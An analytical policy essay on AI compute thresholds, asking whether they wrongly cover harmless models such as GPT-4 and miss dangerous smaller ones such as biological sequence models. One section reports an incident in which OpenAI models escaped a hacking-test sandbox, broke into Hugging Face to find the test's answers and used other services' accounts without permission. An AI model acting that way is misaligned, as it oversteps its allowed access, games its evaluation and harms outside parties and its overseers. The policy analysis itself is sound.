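GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and several companies soon had models of similar ability, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that training these models took about 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP each, which is above the European threshold. The argument from hindsight is that the models were not dangerous and the threshold was too low, because very many people have used them for years, some of whom must have had bad intentions, and no catastrophe followed.

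Early experiments support the same conclusion but are weak evidence on their own. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews two of them. In the first, three groups of three or four students used GPT-4 and other chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the researchers saw potential for the models to help. But the experiment had no comparison group with only a search engine. The second, by the RAND Corporation, divided 45 people into 15 teams, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were.

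*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the RAND study's p-value as 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 64% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the models made no difference. A study with 15 teams split about evenly has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which means the average team with a model would beat about 93% of the teams without one. The RAND study could easily have missed a smaller but important effect, and it tested models from summer 2023.

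Years of real use seem to offer a much larger sample, but the number that matters is how many people seriously attempted an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance that GPT-4-class models could enable a biological catastrophe. Suppose also that, if they could, each serious attempt would have succeeded 10% of the time. After n attempts and no catastrophe, Bayes' rule gives the remaining probability that the models had the capability:

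P = (0.2 × 0.9^n) / (0.2 × 0.9^n + 0.8)

| Serious attempts without a catastrophe | Probability that the models had the capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.1% |

A billion people asking for recipes and help with essays would not change these figures. Very few people try to commit mass murder with a pathogen, so the true number of attempts with biological weapons is probably near the top of the table. Such attempts can also take years, so some may still be under way. The argument is stronger for hacking, because criminals attack computers every day. Wan and colleagues cite a 2024 Microsoft report that attackers may already have been using language models to study targets and look for flaws. If GPT-4 had made catastrophic attacks easy, somebody would probably have carried one out, though investigators don't always learn which tools an attacker used.

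The absence of a catastrophe also reflects safeguards as well as the models themselves, because most people used GPT-4-class models through services that refused dangerous requests and could ban users. Llama 3.1 is an exception because users could remove its safeguards, but far fewer people had the means to run it privately.

The models have also become more useful since their release. An Epoch AI article co-written with Google DeepMind staff describes how Anthropic made its Claude models much better at programming with Claude Code, software that gives them access to tools and databases. In 2024, Google researchers found that a multi-step framework made existing models considerably better at finding software flaws. A year without serious incidents from a basic chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the same model would be safe with better tools.

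A good record for one generation does not carry over to the next. Although GPT-4 seemed harmless, Transformer proposed in 2024 setting a threshold between GPT-4's compute and what people then expected GPT-5 to use, testing every model above it, and raising it if GPT-5-level models showed nothing dangerous. Within a year of that article, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology. Since GPT-5 used less compute than expected, a threshold near the top of that range would have missed it.

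Later test results are better evidence about GPT-4-class models than the absence of a catastrophe. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI considered its best reasoning models close to being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm. If that was right, GPT-4o and its contemporaries were probably well short of that point, since GPT-4o scored about 15 points below the reasoning models on the older virology test and barely above the human average. The closed GPT-4-class models, as their developers sold them in 2023 and 2024, therefore probably lacked dangerous capabilities in biology as well as hacking. That would make them false alarms under the European threshold, although nobody could have known this with much confidence when they came out.

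## Smaller models that turned out to be dangerous

If GPT-4 and its contemporaries were false alarms, raising the compute threshold would prevent similar ones, but it would also miss more models that have a dangerous capability despite modest training compute. The most likely misses so far are biological models, which need little compute, and recent language models that reached the frontier with less compute than outsiders had assumed.

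### What biological models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. They can write DNA the same way, with only four letters. A biological language model learns from such strings much as GPT-3 learned from English. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 with several partners in 2025. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of DNA from up to a million letters before it. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, fills in hidden parts of proteins. It also works with a protein's three-dimensional shape, so a user can specify part of a shape and get a sequence that should fold into it.

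Researchers use these models to judge mutations. They compare the probability that the model gives to a sequence with and without the change:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

If the mutated version is a thousandth as probable, the score is about −6.9. A very negative score suggests that the mutation breaks something, because evolution tends to weed out such changes. Evo 2's developers used such scores to separate harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

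The models can also write new sequences. EvolutionaryScale used ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. The worry is that an expert could apply the same ability to a pathogen. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argues that such tools may pose greater risks than chatbots, which have received most of the attention.

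### The special threshold

President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. According to *Cutting-edge AI tools revolutionizing scientific research in life sciences*, companies had to inform the government before launching a model above the lower threshold.

The order did not explain the figure, but the most likely reason for it is that 10^26 would have covered no biological models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* notes that biological tools take less compute than general-purpose frontier models. One of the largest when the order came out in October 2023 was xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training compute was six times the special threshold and less than a hundredth of the general one.

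EvolutionaryScale published the figure for ESM3 in this table. The others come from the usual formula and the developers' own numbers.

| Model | Type of sequence | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo (2024), 7 billion parameters | DNA | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | DNA | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 |
| xTrimoPGLM | Protein | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Protein | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 |
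| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 are far above the special threshold of 10^23 but well below the European one of 10^25. The smaller Evo 2 is so close to 10^23 that whether it crosses the threshold would depend on how its compute is counted. EvolutionaryScale published a version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion parameters, which would have needed about 12 trillion tokens to reach 10^23, far more than even the largest version used. President Trump revoked the order a month before Evo 2 came out, so the special threshold never applied to it.

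*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* also points out that whether a model counts as biological often depends on the share of biological data in its training, which a developer can easily change. If a developer trains a model on DNA and then adds slightly more English text than DNA, the model is no longer mainly biological. Its compute threshold then rises from 10^23 to 10^26 operations, even though it has seen the same DNA.

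### The data that Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals, plants and fungi, but kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. They did this to make the model bad at working with human pathogens, and in their tests it predicted the excluded kind of virus poorly. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) places sequences of these viruses on the first of five proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, because a model could learn the viruses' general patterns from them. Leaving the data out is only a partial safeguard for a model with public weights, since others can train it further.

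A version of Evo 2 trained on the excluded viruses could have used exactly the same training compute. The special threshold would have applied equally to both versions, but not to a model a thirtieth of the size whose developer had not excluded the viruses.

*ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for DNA and RNA models on viruses, reports controlled experiments in which the variety of viruses and other organisms in the training data affected results more than the number of parameters did. A small model retrained on more varied data did 67.5% better than the original. The experiments compared parameters rather than compute, but a regulator looking at compute would also miss the effect of more varied data. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies laboratory measurements of what sequences do as a current bottleneck for more capable models. If so, access to these measurements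 may be a better indicator of a model's potential than its training compute.

It is less clear how dangerous today's biological models are. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo and Evo 2 to design complete bacteriophage genomes. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Evo was trained with only about an eighth of the compute at the special threshold. However, the viruses can't infect people, and the researchers had skills and equipment that most attackers lack.

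*ViroBench* also found that models did worse on viruses unlike those they had trained on, and that a sequence a model rates as likely may not work biologically. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) summarises a US National Academies report from the same year, which concluded that biological models still had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for layers of defence before the ability to make bioweapons with AI becomes "undeniably advanced", which implies there is still time.

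### The index of biological tools

In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index that rated biological tools by how worrying they were. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes the method. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They narrowed these to 57 leading tools and scored each on two things: capabilities relevant to misuse, and how mature and available the tool was. They then combined the scores into a rating. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools rated Red and Amber:

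| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red (action recommended) | 13 | 23% |
| Amber (consider action) | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

More than 60% of the Red tools were open source, which means at least eight of the 13.

The researchers chose the 57 tools because they were at the leading edge, so it doesn't follow that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. If none of the others deserved a Red rating, the share of all tools rated Red would be about 1%. A Red rating also doesn't prove that a tool has a dangerous capability. Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools, which would be unnecessary if the index were conclusive.

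The index can't show directly whether riskier tools used more compute, because the researchers did not score compute. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools the researchers assessed. Outsiders therefore can't easily add compute figures. But Zakaria says many biological tools need only modest compute. No known biological model had reached 10^25 FLOP, so all 13 Red tools were almost certainly below every general threshold now in law. Most were probably below 10^23 FLOP too, because only a few biological models had passed that figure by 2025.

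Compute would have been a poor guide to these ratings even if the researchers had recorded it. Half of what they scored was maturity and availability, and publishing a tool makes it more available without increasing its training compute. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also bases its risk tiers on a combination of capability, accessibility and possible consequences, and treats the tiers as dependent on context.

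A model's danger may also depend on what other models it is used with. Zakaria expects the barriers to misuse to fall if general-purpose AI takes over the planning and runs the biological tools, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on the same combination. An agent could do the planning that a protein model can't, and use the protein model for design work beyond its own ability. Neither model's training compute would measure what the two can do together. ChatGPT agent couldn't install a protein-design program in July 2025, but agents have improved a lot since then.

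### Claude models below 10^26

General-purpose models can fall below a threshold because their developers use compute efficiently. Sam McCandlish disclosed in a post on X that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. McCandlish knows the company's records and co-authored the 2020 paper that introduced scaling laws for language models.

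However, McCandlish gave no figure for any particular model in the post and did not explain what the totals included. That could matter a great deal for a model near the threshold, because California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A total for pre-training alone would not show whether such a model was under 10^26.

An earlier sign of the same thing appeared at the European threshold. OpenAI rated o3-mini, which was probably below that threshold, as medium risk for autonomy a month before it rated GPT-4.5 as low risk.

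McCandlish's statement is about capability, and a capable model is not necessarily dangerous. But when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added special protections against biological and chemical weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was presumably at least as capable in most subjects. So Anthropic has probably released at least one model under 10^26 FLOP that relies on safeguards to keep malicious users from getting help with such weapons, because the company could not rule out that the model could give it. That model would be the best example of a dangerous general-purpose model that the threshold missed, if anyone outside the company could identify it. Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at hacking, would be an even clearer example if it was under the threshold, but McCandlish did not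 say whether it was.

The National Law Review explains that SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model above that threshold. Anthropic is almost certainly a frontier developer, since "most" implies that some of its models were above the threshold. But the duty to publish a report would not cover its smaller models, even those that advanced the frontier.

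### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had been testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with the usual protections against cyberattacks switched off. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI later found that its models had also used a small number of accounts on other services without permission.

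SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, and nobody has shown that it was below the law's threshold. Whatever these models' compute, OpenAI almost certainly counts as a frontier developer, since GPT-4.5 alone probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. OpenAI's revenue is also well above the $500 million at which the law's strictest duties begin.

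The better explanation is the harm that an incident has to cause. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it defines four kinds:

| Kind of incident | How the Hugging Face case compares |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No sign that anyone touched OpenAI's weights |
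| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable, but the law excludes tests designed to bring out this behaviour |

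KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives both the harm requirement and the exclusion for tests as reasons. The harm requirement is the stronger reason. A strict reader could say that the exclusion doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would get around the company's own controls. But that reading would help the state only with the fourth kind of incident, and the state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, not just that they had broken out.

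In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports the state's view that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, which depends on what happened rather than how much compute went into the models.

Compute could still have mattered if the harm had been worse. All four definitions depend on a "frontier model", which California defines as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the models involved had been trained with less, OpenAI would have had no duty under these definitions to report the incident, even if somebody had died. The prototype was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but as the Claude models show, that doesn't mean training it took more than 10^26 FLOP.

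A report would not have told the public much either, because the text of SB 53 published by the law firm Sidley exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company then asked for a tougher version of a law it had once opposed.

The Hugging Face case was one of many. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. Without compute figures for those models, nobody can tell how many a compute threshold would have missed. The incidents do show that a model can cause harm before its developer releases it, and so before rules that apply at deployment take effect.

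### From "below the threshold" to "safe"

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill partly because focusing on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A California Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of models below the threshold among the amendments to the bill. The exclusion was a choice about whom to burden, made for reasons such as sparing small developers, rather than a finding that smaller models are harmless.

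It is sometimes reasonable to infer that a model is safe because it is small. A language model trained with a thousandth of the compute of its contemporaries is very unlikely to be able to carry out a long attack on a computer network. The inference weakens as the model gets closer to the threshold and as methods improve. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year, so a hundredfold margin lasts only about four years. For biological models, even a large margin offers little reassurance, because the risk depends so much on the training data and on what the model can design.

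Dangerous models below the threshold are also harder to discover than harmless ones above it. When a law makes developers test large models, the results show which of them lack the dangerous capability. Developers have no duty to test models below the threshold, so a dangerous one may look like a harmless one until somebody misuses it. The absence of known dangerous small models is therefore weak evidence that none exist. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites several apparent attempts by individuals to misuse AI products to make bioweapons.

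A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also cause many false alarms. A single threshold low enough to include the original Evo (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP) would also include Stable Diffusion 1.4, Meta's translation model NLLB-200, and well over 200 general-purpose models, most of them far behind the frontier. It would only just exclude the weather model GraphCast. Biden's order avoided this problem by giving biological models their own threshold, although Evo would still have been below it. This works better than a single threshold for all models because the rule is based on training data as well as compute.

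## How well a compute line sorts models

Choosing a compute threshold means trading false alarms against misses. Doctors make the same tradeoff when they use a cheap scan to decide which patients to send for an expensive examination, and the arithmetic of medical screening also applies to AI models.

### The threshold as a screening test

Two ratios summarise how well a threshold avoids false alarms (harmless models above it) and misses (dangerous models below it):

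precision = dangerous models above the threshold / all models above the threshold

recall = dangerous models above the threshold / all dangerous models

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 1,000 models in a year and 40 of them are above the compute threshold. Six of the 1,000 have the dangerous capability, and five of those six are above the threshold.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
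|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Below the threshold | 1 | 959 | 960 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

Precision is 5/40, or 12.5%, so seven out of eight models above the threshold are false alarms. Recall is 5/6, or 83%, so the regulator misses one dangerous model in six. The threshold still does about 20 times better than chance, since 40 models picked at random would include only 0.24 dangerous ones on average.

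If a proper dangerous-capability evaluation costs $1 million, testing the 40 models costs $40 million, while testing all 1,000 would cost $1 billion. Now suppose that the regulator lowers the threshold tenfold, so that it covers 150 models, including all six dangerous ones:

| | Original threshold | Ten times lower | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 40 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous models among them | 5 | 6 | 6 |
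| Precision | 12.5% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Recall | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Cost of testing | $40 million | $150 million | $1 billion |

The first five dangerous models cost $8 million each to find, and the sixth costs $110 million. The extra testing is worth the cost if finding the sixth model has at least an 11% chance of preventing $1 billion in damage. A biological attack could do far more damage than that, so a much smaller probability would be enough.

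Evaluations can also be wrong. Suppose they detect 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. With the original threshold, the regulator would flag about six models, four of them dangerous. If it tested all 1,000, it would flag about 55, only five of them dangerous. A filter therefore saves money and also keeps false alarms from far outnumbering the dangerous models found.

### The case for an initial filter

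The main argument for using compute as a filter is that it avoids needless testing. Transformer argues that measuring danger directly, without a threshold, as some critics want, would force developers to run thousands of evaluations on models that are expected to pose no risk. Many startups could not afford this, though large companies could. In its example, a university that spent $100,000 on training a model would have to spend ten times as much on testing it.

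Heim and Koessler want the filter to let regulators see where large-scale risks may be developing and to make companies spend enough on understanding them. They would also allow some precautions to depend on compute alone, as long as a company can drop them once they turn out to be unnecessary. The case for a crude filter depends mainly on limiting its consequences in this way. A false alarm that leads only to a test costs $1 million and takes perhaps a few weeks, whereas one that keeps a useful model off the market forfeits whatever the model would have been worth.

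Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report the views of 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society, who answered in autumn 2024. The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, but they disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play. Some valued them because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them, and others thought that companies could game them or that they would soon stop working. The survey is less informative about whether thresholds are desirable at all, because Schuett and colleagues did not ask that directly and acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they are.

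### Objections to the filter

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) objects that compute thresholds burden models that may be no more dangerous than those below the threshold. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in the rules, and its paper relies heavily on the essay by Hooker, who led its research lab. The paper contrasts compute with thresholds for low birth weight and for the risk of aircraft hitting obstacles, where the measure has a direct and well-documented relationship with the harm. The contrast is fair, because the evidence for compute is much weaker. But doctors treat a low birth weight as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that a baby is ill, and Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute in the same way.

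The burden of testing depends on how much the model costs to train. By Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimates, a $1 million test would add about 1.4% to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run and 14% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run. The first increase is easy to absorb, but the second could matter to a small company, particularly since the model would turn out to be harmless seven times out of eight.

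A more serious objection is that dangerous models below the threshold can go entirely unchecked, because developers have no duty to test them. Randomly testing one in 20 of the 960 models below the threshold in the example would cost $48 million and have only a 5% chance of including the dangerous one.

Cohere also warns that a threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it instead of reducing risk. If the developers of two of the five dangerous models above the threshold instead trained equally capable ones just below it, recall would fall from 83% to 50% and precision from 12.5% to about 8%. Transformer considers outright concealment very unlikely, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would risk a great deal by lying about it to the government. However, developers can stay under the threshold without lying by using better training methods.

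The last objection is that legislators and officials tend to attach further duties to a threshold once it exists. In January 2025 the Biden administration reused the 10^26 FLOP figure from its executive order, where it had triggered reporting duties, in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of rules meant to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. Models above 10^26 FLOP became "controlled models" that faced a host of requirements (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). European developers of models above 10^25 FLOP must also reduce systemic risks and protect the model and its hardware against attack, in addition to testing, and this costs money whether or not the model is dangerous. Each duty that applies regardless of the test results weakens the case for tolerating false alarms.

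### How many models are above the thresholds

A filter is useful only if it leaves a manageable number of models to test. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast how that number would grow. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017–2023, when models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest used roughly 90% of all training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

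The table gives the median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Threshold (FLOP) | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2024 was close to 24, the number of models Epoch AI had found above 10^25 FLOP. They also checked their method against the counts for 2020–2023, which all fell within their intervals. That check is weaker because they built the method with data from the same years.

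Their counts for 2023 were four models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23, so each tenfold cut in the threshold would have covered about three to five times as many models. The rise from 40 to 150 in the invented example is therefore realistic. The true increase at the lower thresholds was probably larger, because the data cover only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. In May 2025, only 156 of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP met that standard, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

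Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and over 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's forecast is similar, but both rely on the same database, so their agreement only mildly supports either. Epoch AI counts training runs rather than products, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count as one. A regulator that treated every released variant separately would count more models.

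### What the latest counts show

The most recent detailed count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, is Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33. Epoch AI identified another 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but might be above it. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Eight of the less precise ones were between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close enough to the threshold that a typical error could mean the model was below it.

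Three of the 33 models were video generators: OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI has no training details for them, but inferred that they were above the 10^25 FLOP threshold because viewers preferred their videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which was reportedly slightly below it, and because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had plenty of chips. If the inference is right, these are the first single-task models known to have passed the threshold.

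The list also allows a very rough estimate of the European threshold's precision. If five of the 33 models had a dangerous capability, precision was 15%. That five includes Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with special protections as a precaution. Nobody knows the real number, but the evidence suggests that most of the others, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, had no dangerous capability.

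According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, in 2024 developers announced about two new models a month trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. At that pace, the total would have reached about 45 by the end of 2025, matching Kumar and Manning's median for that year, and would reach almost 70 by the end of 2026, slightly below their 2026 median.

The figures for 2026 are much worse, because developers disclose less. On 2 December 2026 Our World in Data reported that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and that many of those are the newest leading models. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is only twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which came out 19 months earlier, whereas the long-run growth rate for notable models, 4.3-fold a year, would have produced a tenfold increase.

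Some larger models may be missing from the data, but Anthropic's disclosure also suggests that leading developers have needed less compute than forecasters expected. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes McCandlish's later clarification that the company's totals include post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26 FLOP. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 is probably towards the lower end of the forecasts, but no public count can confirm this.

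### A threshold that moves with the largest model

Kumar and Manning also examined thresholds set relative to the largest training run so far. A regulator could, for instance, find the largest existing model and apply its rules for the next three months to any new model with at least a tenth as much compute. The number of new models covered each year would stay roughly constant from 2025 to 2028:

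| Coverage | New models a year (median) |
|---|---|
| Within a factor of about 3 of the largest | 6–8 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 14–16 |
| Within a factor of about 30 | 20–24 |

A steady workload would help a small agency, but the intervals are wide, with the middle row ranging from about 6 to 35 models a year.

With GPT-6 Astra as the largest model, the factor-of-ten threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as the American threshold. If another company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26. A new model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP would escape testing, although it would be no safer than before the threshold rose. Kumar and Manning recognise that a relative threshold makes sense only if risk depends on how far a model is from the frontier and not just on what it can do. Developers would also have to know how much compute their competitors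 had used, which most keep secret.

### How a fixed threshold ages

If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given danger by a factor of g a year, a threshold of T today is equivalent after t years to

T / g^t

With g = 3, in the middle of the measured range for general capability, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years to cover the same danger. The result is sensitive to the rate:

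| Yearly factor | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

At threefold a year, the American threshold would need to fall to the European level after about 2.1 years. This calculation depends on its starting point, T, which should be the compute of the first model that has the dangerous capability. Nobody showed in 2023 that this was 10^26 FLOP. Cohere observed in 2024 that probably no existing model had reached the thresholds then used in the United States.

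Claude Opus 4 is a better starting point for estimating how much compute a model needs to pose a biological weapons risk. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic probably trained it with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, though it calls the estimate speculative. If the compute needed to match a model falls threefold a year, then a year and a half or so after Opus 4's release, an equivalent would take roughly 1 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is at or above the European threshold but well below the American one. If Anthropic was right to add protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, developers can now build a model that needs similar protections without coming under a 10^26 FLOP rule. The threefold rate is for general capability, though, and the rate for help with biological weapons could be different.

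As methods improve, more of the models above a fixed threshold have the dangerous capability, so precision rises. But more of those below it have the capability too, so recall falls. Suppose that, four years later in the invented example, 80 models are above the threshold and 30 of them have the capability, as do 30 models below it. Precision has risen from 12.5% to 37.5%, while recall has fallen from 83% to 50%. A regulator who tested only the models above the threshold would miss the fall in recall and might conclude that the threshold was working better.

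### Reasons to raise it

Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold. Developers may test the models above it and find little risk. Smaller companies also become subject to the rules as the price of computation halves every two years. A 10^25 FLOP training run that cost $7 million would cost under $2 million after four years, and a $1 million test would then increase the cost by more than half. Society may also adapt, for example by fixing the software flaws that a model could have exploited, so that a once dangerous capability is no longer dangerous.

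Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. Transformer leaves the long-term question open but distinguishes between tracking when a dangerous capability first emerges and dealing with it once it has spread to smaller models. A threshold used to track emergence should rise. If every model up to a certain size has passed serious tests, the next unexpected dangerous capability is more likely to come from a larger one, and testing more small models wastes money. A threshold used to deal with the spread of a capability should fall at the rate of algorithmic progress, since each year more developers can build a model that has it.

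If the largest training runs grow 4.3-fold a year and the compute needed for a known danger falls threefold a year, the gap between these two thresholds widens about 13-fold a year, or about 170-fold in two years, so a single number cannot serve as both for long.

A reasonable rule is to raise the threshold for a danger that no model has shown, and to start lowering it when a model first shows that danger, unless society has learned to absorb it. The growing number of small companies under the rules is a weaker reason to raise a threshold, because it isn't evidence that models have become safer. It shows that the duties have become too expensive for some of those companies, which legislators can fix by making the duties cheaper.

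### Other first filters

Regulators could choose which models to test by something other than training compute. The table compares the main alternatives.

| Filter | When it is available | Cost to measure | Link with dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Low | Moderate, weaker as methods improve |
| Spending on the model | Before training | Low | Probably weaker than compute |
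| The company's revenue or total spending | Once a year or quarter | Very low | Weak for any one model |
| Number of users | After release | Low | Weak |
| Benchmark scores | After training | Moderate | Stronger, but open to gaming |

A spending threshold has most of the same faults as a compute threshold, because spending on a model is roughly its training compute multiplied by a price. It also treats the same computation differently when two companies pay different amounts for it. Its advantage is that a fixed dollar amount buys more computation each year, so small companies don't come under the rules merely because chips get cheaper.

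A threshold on a company's total spending can cover models that a per-model threshold misses. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. At Heim and Koessler's price, the quarterly sum would pay for about 140 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, though much of it presumably goes on running models for customers. Any plausible threshold for company spending would include Anthropic, even if most of its models were below 10^26 FLOP. A revenue threshold, which some laws already use alongside compute, works similarly but misses a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet. Neither measure identifies which of a company's models to test, and both would miss a small group training a biological model.

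The number of users is known too late to help address the harms that compute thresholds are meant for. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype with no public users. Heim and Koessler would consider the number of users alongside compute to identify the most widely used models, whose faults affect the most people.

Benchmark scores are closer to what regulators care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition would cover an efficiently trained Claude model and downloadable models that are four to seven months behind in hacking. It would not cover specialised biological models. It also has the same weakness as a threshold relative to the largest training run, because it stops covering a dangerous model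 once the frontier is more than a year ahead of it.

"Effective compute", a measure that falls between compute and benchmarks, multiplies training compute by the gain from better methods. If methods improve threefold each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP after two years counts as 9 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain compute but much harder to measure. The regulator would have to know how efficient each developer's methods were, and efficiency varies enormously between developers.

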